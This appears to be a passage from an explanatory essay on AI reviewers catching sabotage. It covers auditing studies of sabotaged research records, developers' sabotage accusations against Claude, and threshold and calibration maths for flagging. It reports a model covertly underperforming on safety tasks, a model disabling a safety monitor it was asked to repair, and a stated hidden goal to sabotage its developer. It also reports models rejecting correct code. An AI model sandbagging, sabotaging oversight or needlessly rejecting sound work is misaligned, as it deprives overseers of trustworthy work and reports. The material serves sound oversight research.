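A stricter mode discards any saved input on which the two versions behave differently. It restored detection to 90% for commits and 84% for releases, but false alarms rose to about 3% and 18% because it also discarded legitimate evidence of normal behavior. The team suggests using this mode on randomly chosen changes, so that an attacker can't know which changes it will check.

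## Sabotaged research records

LILY can compare a program with its previous version, but an original experiment has none, and nobody knows in advance what its result should be. A reviewer therefore has to judge from the record whether the researcher worked honestly. This is becoming a practical problem because leading AI companies plan to automate much of their research, including safety research.

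In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and language models can distinguish sabotaged research records from honest ones. The team, mostly from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gave the auditors good reason to be suspicious, but the human auditors still gave sabotaged and honest records similar ratings.

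### Ten questions and 22 records

The team chose ten new research questions, such as whether a model behaves differently when a prompt tells it to adopt another model's identity. One expert researcher answered all ten honestly, then deliberately produced misleading conclusions for nine of them, twice for three of those nine. This gave ten honest records and twelve sabotaged ones.

Each record contained the final report, the code, the results, and a log of file changes and commands, but not the researcher's private notes or conversations with coding agents. An auditor could therefore see what the researcher did and in what order, but usually not why.

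Twenty-five people with varying experience in machine learning carried out 104 audits, 55 of sabotaged records and 49 of honest ones. Nobody audited two records on the same question. The auditors had 90 minutes of active work for each audit, not counting time when experiments or AI agents ran unattended. They could use any AI agent released by June 1, 2026, rerun the code, and pay for as many new experiments as they liked. They also received two audits of each record by Claude Opus 4.8, except in 11 early audits, when they received one.

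After 30, 60 and 90 minutes, the auditors gave their credence, or estimated probability, that the researcher had sabotaged the experiment. They also had to name five specific things that might be sabotage and propose a fix for each. The team compared these guesses with the 33 flaws the researcher had planted. It classed 17 of the flaws as major because they would badly distort the main conclusion unless corrected. A guess counted as a full identification only if it was precise enough for the fix to work.

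Nine language models audited the same records, each using two procedures, for a total of 396 reports. They could not run experiments.

### An even chance of sabotage

The team told the human auditors that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. This removed the usual reason for charity, which is that sabotage is rare. The auditors also knew they were looking for sabotage, so they could not fail by never considering the author's intentions, as Todoist's reviewer apparently did.

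The AI auditors got the same figure and were told to start from a credence of 50%. Their prompts encouraged suspicion in other ways too. One procedure's prompts described the sabotage as "designed to look innocuous" and had an agent imagine itself as the saboteur, then search the record for what it would have done. Both procedures also included a warning against excessive suspicion and a demanding standard of proof. Unexpected code was not in itself evidence of sabotage, because "every codebase has quirks", and the auditors could make an accusation only if they found a clear error whose correction would change the main result.

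### What people concluded

After 90 minutes, the median credence was 54% for sabotaged records and 40% for honest ones. The AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77. That is not significantly better than guessing, though the interval also includes fairly good discrimination.

The next table shows how many audits would have raised a flag at different thresholds.

| Credence needed for a flag | Audits of sabotaged records flagged | Audits of honest records flagged |
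|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 of 55 (82%) | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| 50% | 30 of 55 (55%) | 17 of 49 (35%) |
| 54% | 28 of 55 (51%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| 70% | 12 of 55 (22%) | 10 of 49 (20%) |

Lowering the threshold from 54% to 30% would have caught 17 more cases of sabotage but raised 21 more false alarms. Raising it to 70% would not have made the flags more reliable, because the auditors were at least 70% confident of sabotage almost as often for honest records as for sabotaged ones. Even at the 50% threshold, if only 1% of records were sabotaged, about 98% of the flags would be false.

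A strong truth bias can't explain these results. The auditors judged the record more likely honest in 57 of the 104 audits, and 49 of the records were honest. A difference that small could be chance. Their probabilities were still of little use, because answering 50% every time would have given a slightly smaller average squared error (0.250, compared with 0.264).

The AUROC pools all auditors' ratings, so it may somewhat understate how well individual auditors rank records. If a trusting auditor's 30% means the same as a wary auditor's 60%, each could be ranking records more accurately than the pooled ratings suggest. Most people audited too few records to check this.

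More time helped a little, if at all. The AUROC rose from 0.51 after 30 minutes to 0.59 after 90, but the interval for the change includes zero. Auditors learned the truth about each record after auditing it, but those who audited more records did not clearly improve.

### Suspicion without a diagnosis

The human auditors had 155 opportunities to identify a planted flaw, counting each flaw once for every person who audited the record. They fully identified it in 27 cases (17%), partly identified it in 14, and missed it in 114. Sixteen of the 33 flaws were missed by every auditor.

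In 32 of the 55 audits of sabotaged records, the auditor did not even partly identify a major flaw. Yet 30 of the 55 ended with a credence above 50%, so at least seven reached the right verdict without finding anything that explained the false conclusion. Judging reviewers by their verdicts alone therefore overstates how much they understood, as it did in the experiment in which models flagged vulnerable files but cited the wrong lines.

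Finding one flaw didn't lead auditors to the rest. In one record, all five auditors found the same major flaw within half an hour, because a result in the record pointed to it and the AI audits had identified it. None of the five auditors found the other two major flaws.

### People and language models compared

The best models did better than the human auditors on both measures, but none of the differences is statistically significant.

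| Auditor | AUROC | Difference from people (95% interval) | Flaws fully identified | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 0.59 | – | 17% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | +0.15 (−0.11 to +0.39) | 26% | +8 (−2 to +17) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | +0.14 (−0.04 to +0.33) | 32% | +14 (−6 to +34) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | +0.06 (−0.16 to +0.26) | 27% | +10 (−2 to +22) |

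The intervals are wide because the study covers only ten research questions, all answered by one person. Shenoy and colleagues think the leading models probably identify flaws better than people, but they are less sure that the models are better at telling the two kinds of record apart.

The comparison was uneven. People could run experiments and the models could not, but Astra and Fable 5.1 came out after the cutoff for the AI tools that people could use. The team had also refined the models' prompts on records from the first four questions, which were part of the test set. This does not seem to explain the models' lead, because the gap was larger on the other six questions, where AUROC was 0.79 for Fable 5.1, 0.75 for Astra and 0.51 for people.

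Even an AUROC of 0.74 would be a risky basis for blocking a research result, let alone accusing somebody.

Across the nine models, general capability correlated strongly with finding flaws (0.84) and less strongly with separating sabotaged records from honest ones (0.59). Nine related models are not enough to establish a general rule, but some that found flaws relatively well still gave credences that differed little between sabotaged and honest records. This suggests that reading an experiment well and judging its author are different skills.

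### Why a flaw does not prove intent

The auditors' instructions include an example about teaching models to play chess. In it, some training methods help a little, but a researcher tries only an unsuitable one and reports that training doesn't help. The code works and the numbers are real. A careful auditor can see that the conclusion doesn't follow, but an honest researcher might have made the same choice out of haste or inexperience, or because the budget ran out.

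A weak experiment has many possible innocent causes, unlike code that runs commands sent by a stranger, which has almost no honest use. An innocent explanation for an odd experiment is therefore often reasonable, even when the reviewer has been told that half the records are sabotaged. Starting from even odds, the reviewer should raise its estimate of the probability of sabotage only to the extent that the flaw is more common in sabotaged work than in honest work. If the flaw is about equally common in both, the estimate should stay near 50%.

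The honest records also had weaknesses. In one, the researcher trained a model to predict how further training would change other models. The predictions improved when the training data grew from 940 examples of one kind to 6,570 examples of seven kinds, but the researcher did not have the budget to test whether the amount or the variety of data had made the difference, and acknowledged this in the report. An auditor looking for poor experimental design could reasonably list this as a flaw, but would be wrong to conclude that the researcher had sabotaged the work.

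The team deliberately left such imperfections in place because it wanted the honest records to show a competent person's best effort under time pressure rather than perfectly checked research. Some of the 17 flags on honest records may therefore have pointed to real mistakes. The study can't show how many, because the team would have had to rerun the experiments with each proposed fix to find out.

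A surprising result isn't a reliable sign of sabotage. Before six of the honest experiments, three or four researchers predicted the main findings. On average, with questions weighted by importance, 40% of their answers were right, 28% were partly right and 33% were wrong. If honest work surprises experts this often, an auditor who distrusts every unexpected result will raise many false alarms.

Auditors also did not become more suspicious as the damage grew. Language models compared each sabotaged report with its honest counterpart and rated how far the conclusions differed. These ratings barely correlated with the credences of the human auditors (0.10) or the model auditors (0.02). The auditors had no honest version for comparison, so even a badly wrong report could still look sound.

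### Right answers with low confidence

Correct diagnoses often came with little confidence. For sabotaged records, guesses that matched a planted flaw had a median credence of 30%, compared with 20% for other guesses, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. Shenoy and colleagues point out that a research team could receive a correct diagnosis and still not know which fix to apply.

These figures reflect the human auditors' estimates of whether a fix would make the results more accurate, not whether the researcher had done something on purpose, so they aren't evidence of charity. The auditors also had to submit five guesses, however many they believed. Only 64 of the 259 human guesses about sabotaged records, about 25%, matched a planted flaw. The auditors' typical confidence was therefore roughly appropriate, but they lacked a way to tell their good guesses from their bad ones.

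Testing the fixes might have helped distinguish flaws that ruined a result from flaws that only made it a little noisier, which can otherwise look much alike. About 55% of the later audit reports mention a validation experiment or a fresh analysis of the data, but only eight of 93 mention a long new experiment.

Some auditors found a planted flaw and then dropped it. After 30 minutes, they had at least partly identified a flaw in 33 cases, but by 90 minutes 11 of these had become misses. The auditors may have convinced themselves of an innocent explanation. They were also limited to five guesses, so they may have replaced the correct guess with one they liked better. Differences in grading could also explain some of the changes.

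This suggests that splitting the same audit time into separate, shorter audits could find more flaws. Three 30-minute audits together earned 39% of the available credit for major flaws, compared with 25% for one 90-minute audit, when partial answers counted as half. But the higher score depends on someone being able to pick out the correct diagnoses, and the auditors' own confidence would be a poor guide.

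### Reasons for clearing a sabotaged record

The study comes closest to showing interpretive charity in the audits of a record where the researcher had left out a method that the research question allowed. Of the three people who audited it, one fully identified the omission and two missed it, but all three put the probability of sabotage below 50%.

The auditor who found the omission may have given a low rating because they took it for an honest choice, which would be charity. Or they may have doubted that the missing method would have changed the result, and under the instructions, errors too small to affect the main conclusion were not sabotage. The rating alone doesn't show which reason applied. The auditors explained their credences at every checkpoint, but the paper does not collect their reasons for clearing sabotaged records.

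A better form would ask the auditor for the probability that the flaw changed the main conclusion, and then for the probability that the researcher intended this, assuming it did. A high first probability and a low second one would show that the auditor was excusing the researcher, while a low first probability would show that the auditor doubted the flaw's importance.

In the AI procedures, an agent that investigated a suspected flaw in depth had to give one probability that the flaw was deliberate sabotage and another that it was an honest choice or bug. The team has not reported these probabilities. If it kept the files, it could compare the probabilities for planted flaws with those for flaws in the honest records, and see how often a model found the planted flaw but judged it an honest choice or bug.

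A follow-up study could also repeat the audits with the same records and a different stated base rate. Every auditor in this study was told the base rate was 50%, so the results show that suspicion was not enough for them to distinguish sabotaged records from honest ones well, but can't show how much more charitable they would have been in ordinary work.

### When suspicion falls on honest mistakes

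In November 2026, several developers treated flaws in Claude's work as proof of intent and accused it of deliberately spoiling machine-learning projects. According to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), one of them asked Google's Gemini to audit projects that Claude had worked on, and Gemini reported that Claude had actively decided to slow down the developer's tools. Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic employee, replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He wrote that Claude makes mistakes and other agents may find them, but that this does not make them sabotage.

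Arbus was defending an employer's product, and the suspicion had some basis. For two days in June, Anthropic had limited some of Claude Fable 5's help with language-model research without telling users. Still, the evidence for deliberate sabotage was weak. *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that after Xinya Du corrected an experiment on the question, the gap it had found shrank to 7%, which was not statistically significant.

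Some developers had also pressed Claude until it admitted wrongdoing. Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, objected that interrogating a model proves nothing. A model that will agree with an accuser will produce the same confession whether or not it did anything wrong.

Gemini's audit has a similar weakness. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors had to name five possible acts of sabotage even when the record was honest, and the five they named were plausible. A model asked to look for deliberate harm can probably find plausible examples in almost any large project. The audit would have been informative only if the developer had also given Gemini comparable projects by a trusted author, without saying who wrote which.

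### Evidence about intent

Auditors do much better when the author's aim is visible. In an exercise that Anthropic describes, a person working with an auditing agent caught all three sabotaging models and flagged neither of the harmless ones. The sabotage was overt. One model, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, disabled the monitor's ability to detect misbehavior. Another mentioned a "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic" in its written reasoning.

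AI agents often write out their reasoning as they work, whereas logs rarely record human intentions. Shenoy and colleagues cite *RSI Control* (2026), a study of AI agents with hidden objectives, in which access to the agents' reasoning improved detection. Auditors may therefore have a better chance of detecting sabotage in research done by AI agents than in research done by humans, if the agents' reasoning is available and honest.

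A reviewer can also look for a pattern across many tasks instead of judging one record. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra closely matched coding tasks, which differed in whether they were presented as safety research. According to a summary by Shenoy and colleagues, Astra completed fewer of the safety tasks, and much of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and runs in which the model stated that it meant to withhold help. Any single failure could have been an honest mistake, but honest mistakes should be about as common in both groups, so the difference needs another explanation.

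Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that looking for this behavior had once seemed "rather silly and paranoid". That charitable assumption about AI systems in general could have kept anyone from running the comparison.

Astra was also one of the auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' study, and checking safety research for sabotage is itself a safety task. Astra had the highest AUROC of the nine models, so it can hardly have been holding back much, but the study had no matched task outside safety research that could reveal a smaller effect. An AI auditor that clears a sabotaged record may be charitable, may lack the skill to see the problem, or may not be trying, and its report would read much the same in each case.

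## How suspicious a reviewer should be

How suspicious an AI reviewer should be depends mainly on how rare sabotage is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If reviewers sometimes excuse sabotage, making them more suspicious could help. But models also reject a lot of harmless code, and a reviewer that raises too many false alarms can protect a project less well than a more trusting one.

### Rejecting correct code

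Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested whether models can tell if a program meets its written requirements by reading it. They took more than 700 short programming tasks from three public collections and paired a correct program with a faulty one for each task. Five models judged the programs under three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for a brief explanation, and the longest told a model that answered no to explain why and then fix the code.

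The table gives the results for MBPP, the largest collection. Rejecting a correct program is a false alarm, although Jin and Chen call it a false negative because they treat correct code as the thing to detect.

| Model | Correct programs rejected: short prompt | Correct programs rejected: longest prompt | Faulty programs accepted: short prompt | Faulty programs accepted: longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
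| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 87.9% | 3.7% | about 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 62.3% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 39.6% | 10.3% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 88.2% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 74.3% | 5.3% | 4.3% |

On all three collections, every model rejected more correct programs under the longest prompt than under the short one. GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, it rejected 184 correct programs under the short prompt and 451 under the longest, but caught at most 19 more faulty ones. That is at least 14 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught. Asking only for an explanation doubled GPT-4o's false alarm rate on MBPP but lowered Mistral's from 61% to 48%.

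Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for rejecting correct code. In nearly half of the explanations, the model claimed a fault in the logic, often without giving an input that would expose it. In another 14%, the model made up a requirement. GPT-4o sometimes rejected a program that it described as correct in its own explanation. The longest prompt may encourage this fault-finding, since its last two steps make sense only if something is wrong.

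Several of these models are old, and the experiment was about accidental bugs in short exercises, so the results don't show how readily a model suspects an author of sabotage. But a model that reports bugs in a correct function could presumably also see bad intent where there is none.

Running the code removed many of the false alarms. When a model rejected a program and offered a fix, Jin and Chen's filter ran both versions on a set of tests. It overruled the rejection if the original passed and the fix either changed nothing or broke the program. Averaged over the five models, false alarms on MBPP fell from 69% to 29%, and the models accepted almost no more faulty code than before. The filter is a sensible remedy when bugs are accidental, but it could be dangerous with sabotage. The invented export function would pass any test that didn't send the secret header, and so would a version without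 the backdoor. The tests would then show no difference, and the filter would overrule a correct rejection.

### How much of the change is threshold

A prompt can change a reviewer's verdicts by moving its threshold, by changing its discrimination, or both. The measure d′, which the author-label experiment called for earlier, captures discrimination. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, pair it with a measure of the threshold, called the criterion:

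c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A reviewer with a c of 0 misses harmful items as often as it flags harmless ones. A negative c means the reviewer flags items readily, and a positive c means it flags them reluctantly.

The rates that Alexopoulos and colleagues published for their reassuring descriptions are enough to calculate both. Under the neutral wording, GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files and 96.8% of the patched ones:

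d′ = z(97.2%) − z(96.8%) = 1.91 − 1.85 = 0.06

c = −½ × (1.91 + 1.85) = −1.88

After the firm reassurance, it flagged 3.6% and 2.0%:

d′ = z(3.6%) − z(2.0%) = −1.80 + 2.05 = 0.25

c = −½ × (−1.80 − 2.05) = +1.93

Claude Opus 4.5's flagging rates fell from 95.7% and 88.0% under the neutral wording to 88.8% and 71.2% after the reassurance.

| Model | d′: neutral | d′: reassured | c: neutral | c: reassured |
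|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.06 | 0.25 | −1.88 | +1.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.54 | 0.66 | −1.45 | −0.89 |

GPT-4o-mini's threshold moved by 3.8 units, while its discrimination (d′) rose by 0.2. Opus 4.5's threshold moved by about 0.6 and its d′ by 0.1. With roughly 250 files of each kind, chance alone could produce the changes in d′, but not the changes in threshold. The reassurance made both models less willing to flag files but left them about as able to tell vulnerable files from patched ones.

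The d′ values are probably too low, because some flags on patched files pointed to real defects. The formula also assumes that suspicion varies as much among harmful items as among harmless ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal variation in every model it tested, so small differences in d′ may mean little when the threshold has moved this far.

In Jin and Chen's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a d′ of about 1.3 on MBPP under both the short prompt and the longest one. Having to explain and fix as well made it slightly stricter but no more discerning.

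Dong and colleagues asked models whether a tool suited a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, then moved the threshold directly by altering the models' internal activity to make them readier to say yes. Training this shift into four models did not significantly change how well they told suitable tools from unsuitable ones. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to say yes and fell in models that had been too ready. Likewise, making a reviewer more suspicious should help if it flags too little and hurt if it flags too much. GPT-4o-mini and Opus 4.5 already flagged nearly everything under the neutral wording, so a sterner prompt could hardly have helped them.

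A general warning can do harm for the same reason. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices, such as requests for payments or passwords, and a legitimate counterpart of each. The models could act on the notices with simulated tools. With a short warning about deception, Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on 7% of the false notices instead of 29%, but it also acted on only 48% of the legitimate ones instead of 89%. If each refusal counts as a flag, detection rose from 71% to 93% and false alarms from 11% to 52%, so d′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.4. For Gemma 2 27B, the share of false notices acted on fell by a similar amount, from 72% to 52%, but the share of legitimate ones fell only from 99% to 92%.

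### When a flag is worth raising

Decision theory gives a rule for setting the threshold. Let p be the probability that a change is sabotage, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the reviewer flags the change, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because the flag is a waste only if the change is harmless. If the reviewer stays silent, the expected cost is p × M. Flagging is cheaper when

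p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

Doctors have long used the same rule. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to a 1980 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. A doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease exceeds H/(H + B), where H is the harm of needless treatment and B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives an example with a loss of 100 for a false alarm and 500 for a miss, which makes the threshold 100/600, or about 17%.

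The threshold for flagging sabotage could be far lower. Suppose a false alarm wastes one hour of a developer's time and a missed backdoor wastes 1,000 hours of the company's. The reviewer should then flag any change with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being sabotage, or about 0.1%, so it should flag a change even if it is 99% sure that the author is honest.

This removes much of the apparent conflict between charity and vigilance. A reviewer that assumes the odd header in the export function is there to make build testing easier may well have chosen the more likely explanation. It should still flag the header and ask about it, because asking takes little effort and a wrong assumption could do serious harm.

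The threshold also depends on what the flag leads to. An honest author can answer a request to explain a line in a few minutes, but an accusation of sabotage could get an honest developer fired. If a wrongful accusation did nine times as much harm as failing to accuse a real saboteur, the threshold for accusing someone would be 90%. A suspicion score can therefore be high enough to justify a question but too low to justify blocking a change or reporting its author.

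The rule assumes that every correct flag prevents the harm. If people act on only a share r of the correct flags, the benefit of flagging shrinks and the threshold becomes F / (F + r × M). With the values of F and M above and an r of 50%, the threshold doubles to about 0.2%. That is still very low, but r may fall as false alarms increase.

### How often a flag is right

The share of flags that are real depends heavily on the base rate. If b is the base rate, D the detection rate and A the false-alarm rate, then

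share of flags that are real = b × D / [b × D + (1 − b) × A]

In Bulut's study, the reviewer that read summaries of changed model weights had a detection rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, which is good compared with most reviewers in these experiments. The table shows what would happen if it kept those rates over 100,000 items.

| Base rate | Sabotaged items | Real flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
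|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,500 | 1,980 | 81% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 850 | 2,178 | 28% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 85 | 2,198 | 3.7% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. A flag multiplies the odds of sabotage by about 39 (85 divided by 2.2), which raises starting odds of 1 to 999 to only about 1 to 26.

By the cost rule, checking every flag is worthwhile at a base rate of 0.1% if a miss is more than about 26 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, it need only be about 2.6 times as bad. So a reviewer whose flags are nearly all wrong can be worth having, provided people treat each flag as a reason to look and not as a finding of guilt.

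Both of Bulut's rates are uncertain. The 95% interval for detection runs from 73% to 96%, and the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 4.1%. At that upper bound and a base rate of 1%, only 17% of the flags would be real.

A stated probability is misleading if the reviewer assumes the wrong base rate. Bulut's reviewer gave a score from 0 to 100. In 20 reviews it had no summary to read, and it answered exactly 50 every time, as if half of all updates were harmful. Suppose it gives another update a 93% probability of being harmful, or odds of about 13 to 1, and the evidence would justify those odds if half of all updates were harmful. If only 1% are harmful, the correct odds are about 13 to 99, or a probability of 12%.

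The scores looked much better in the test, where 47 of the 367 updates in the main comparison (13%) had a backdoor. The reviewer flagged 47 updates with scores between 60 and 96, and 40 of those flags (85%) were right. A company that saw those results and used the reviewer where sabotage is much rarer would trust the scores far too much.

### When people stop paying attention

Alarm fatigue occurs when people receive so many false alarms that they stop responding properly to real ones. The best-known examples come from hospitals, where monitors sound constantly and staff learn that most alarms need no action. Jin and Chen point out that needless rejections create follow-up work for developers, but they did not test whether developers who receive many of them go on to miss real problems. The size of the effect in AI code review is therefore still unknown, though even a small one could matter.

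If ten of 10,000 pull requests were sabotaged, a reviewer with Bulut's rates would catch an average of 8.5 sabotaged ones and raise about 220 false alarms. Suppose its operators then lowered the threshold so that it caught 95% of the sabotage. If its discrimination stayed the same, at a d′ of about 3, its false-alarm rate would rise to about 8%. It would then catch an average of 9.5 sabotaged requests and raise about 800 false alarms.

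The more suspicious reviewer gives the company one more real flag and 580 more false alarms. If the extra load makes people only about a tenth less likely to recognize a real problem, they will find no more problems than they did with the more trusting reviewer, and if it makes them a quarter less likely, they will find fewer.

A reviewer can make its flags quicker to check by being specific. A flag that names the line and the input that would trigger the harm takes a minute to dismiss if it's wrong, while a vague warning about a possible logic error can take an afternoon. Specific flags lower F in the cost rule, so the reviewer can flag more.

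### Asking for calibrated suspicion

A reviewer is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it turns out to be right. Of all the changes to which it gives a 20% chance of sabotage, about 20% should be sabotaged. Calibrated suspicion is different from strong suspicion, since a calibrated reviewer would give most pull requests a probability close to zero. A prompt might ask for it like this:

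> About one in 1,000 changes to this project is deliberate sabotage. For anything odd, give the best innocent explanation and the best hostile one. Say what evidence would tell them apart, and look for it. Then give the probability that the change is sabotage. A second reviewer checks any change you rate above 1%.

For the export function, the innocent explanation is that automated build tests use the header, and the hostile one is that it's a backdoor. If build tests use the header, some build script should send it. The reviewer can search the project for the header's value, and if nothing sends it, the innocent explanation loses most of its support. A careful saboteur could add a script that sends it, but that script would also need an explanation.

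Nobody seems to have tested this whole prompt on planted sabotage. There is evidence on most of its parts, and it is mixed.

**Stating the base rate.** Most of the assistant models in Laubrock's experiment with German texts overreacted when told what share of the texts were AI-written. The stated share greatly shifted their threshold for answering "AI" but had little effect on how well they told AI texts from human ones. Raising it from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of answering "AI" by 16. Gemma 3 4B's odds rose by a factor of about 40,000, or about 270 when the sentence named the share of human texts first. Laubrock did not test rare events, but a reviewer that overreacts this much could flag almost nothing if told that only one change in 1,000 is sabotage.

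It may be safer to leave the base rate out of the prompt, ask the model to assume even odds, and adjust for the base rate afterward, as in the calculation for the score of 93%. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) describes a way to check such reasoning in code review. Its prompts give a base rate of 50% or 10% and the penalty for each kind of mistake. Some also include a warning of known reliability, so the correct probability can be calculated. With a base rate of 10% and a warning that is right 95% of the time for both good and bad code, the probability of a defect should be 68%. If the model's answer changes when only the penalties change, the model is confusing how likely a defect is with what to do about it.

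**Asking for a probability.** The most relevant evidence on code is discouraging. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write 36,000 short programs and estimate the probability that each was secure. GPT-4o-mini's estimates were on average about 46 percentage points too high, and a third of its programs were insecure even though it had given them at least an 80% chance of being secure. The gap somewhat overstates the overconfidence, because the models were told to assume that the code worked, but Siddiq and colleagues counted code that failed its functional tests as insecure. Misplaced confidence was much more common when the models repaired known vulnerabilities in whole projects, occurring in 70% to 83% of the repairs.

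The models erred on the charitable side when judging their own work, perhaps partly because they were biased in their own favor. None of the three is a current frontier model, and *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that newer models, including the GPT-5 series, were well calibrated on some easier science and mathematics questions.

A model's confidence can be far too high on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a frontier model to estimate its chance of settling each of 100 open conjectures. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled about 10%. It still tended to give higher probabilities to the ones it went on to settle. If the same holds for sabotage, a reviewer's scores could be useful for ranking changes even if they are inaccurate as probabilities. A team could then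 check the highest-scoring changes first and use the results to estimate how likely sabotage is at a given score.

There seems to be no published test of whether the probabilities that models assign to deliberate sabotage are calibrated at realistic base rates. Such a test would be hard to run, because at a base rate of 0.1% a researcher would need 100,000 items to include 100 sabotaged ones. A more practical test could use a higher base rate and correct for the difference.

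The last sentence of the sample prompt, which tells the model to apply the threshold itself, is probably a mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed stating a confidence threshold in the prompt so that models would answer only when their confidence exceeded it. Later work suggests that models follow such thresholds poorly. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, when the penalty for errors rose, models correctly reported much the same confidence, but they did not decline to answer more often, as they should have. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions with a threshold of only 10%, and another in which applying the threshold to the models' stated confidence afterward gave better results. An ordinary program can do that reliably, and the operators can change the threshold without changing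 the model's confidence estimates.

Kanaan and colleagues found a similar gap between judgment and action. The five models each acted on between 27% and 99% of the false notices they had just rated as untrustworthy. Even so, asking for the rating first reduced harmful actions by 15 points on average.

**Requiring two explanations.** The closest evidence is a study of people, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), in which participants judged whether a model's answer was correct without being able to check it. One-sided explanations made them trust wrong answers. Showing them the case both for and against the answer reduced this false trust the most, and they still detected wrong answers well.

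It is less clear whether models benefit in the same way. Siddiq and colleagues had their models list possible vulnerabilities before giving a probability. With this step, at the least random output setting, the share of Gemini 2.0 Flash's programs that were insecure but that the model was confident in rose from 19% to 58%. At the most random setting, GPT-4o-mini's share fell from 35% to 1%. Detailed advice can backfire too. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found that a four-step procedure for rational choice did not reduce models' biases, and that a summary of research on human biases made their answers less rational.

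Looking for evidence may help more than arguing both sides. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), models that saw only the initial information about an alert labeled every malicious case harmless. After a structured search for evidence, GPT-5-mini labeled every malicious case correctly, but it labeled the harmless cases uncertain, which would be a problem for any system that sends uncertain cases to somebody else.

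### The second check

A cheap first reviewer can be suspicious if a better one examines its flags. But flagging medium-suspicion cases is only worthwhile if some of them are real. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) compared counting only "high" suspicion as an attack with counting "medium" suspicion as well. For most models, including "medium" added false alarms and often caught no more attacks, although GPT-5 did better with it on one kind of data.

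If the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, a second check removes most of the false alarms. At a base rate of 1%, the first reviewer in the earlier table produces 850 real flags and 2,178 false alarms. A second reviewer with the same rates would confirm about 722 of the real flags and 48 of the false alarms, so 94% of the confirmed flags would be real. It would also dismiss about 128 real flags.

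A second review by the same model of the same material is not independent of the first. Bulut had 31 summaries reviewed a second time, and every verdict stayed the same. The reviewer wrongly flagged seven clean updates, and it flagged five of them again when it judged them against a different brief. If five-sevenths of the false alarms in the example survived a second check, and all of the real flags did, the share of flags that were real would rise only from 28% to about 35%. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) makes the same point about debates and majority votes among models. If every model starts from the same slanted prompt, the group repeats the slant with more confidence.

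The second reviewer should therefore see something different. It could read the code without the author's description, or check each claim separately, as in the experiment with false notes from an analysis tool. For example, in Bulut's study, a review of the models' weights and a review of their behavior flagged the same 39 of the 47 backdoored updates. The behavioral review alone caught another seven, and the weight review alone caught the last one.
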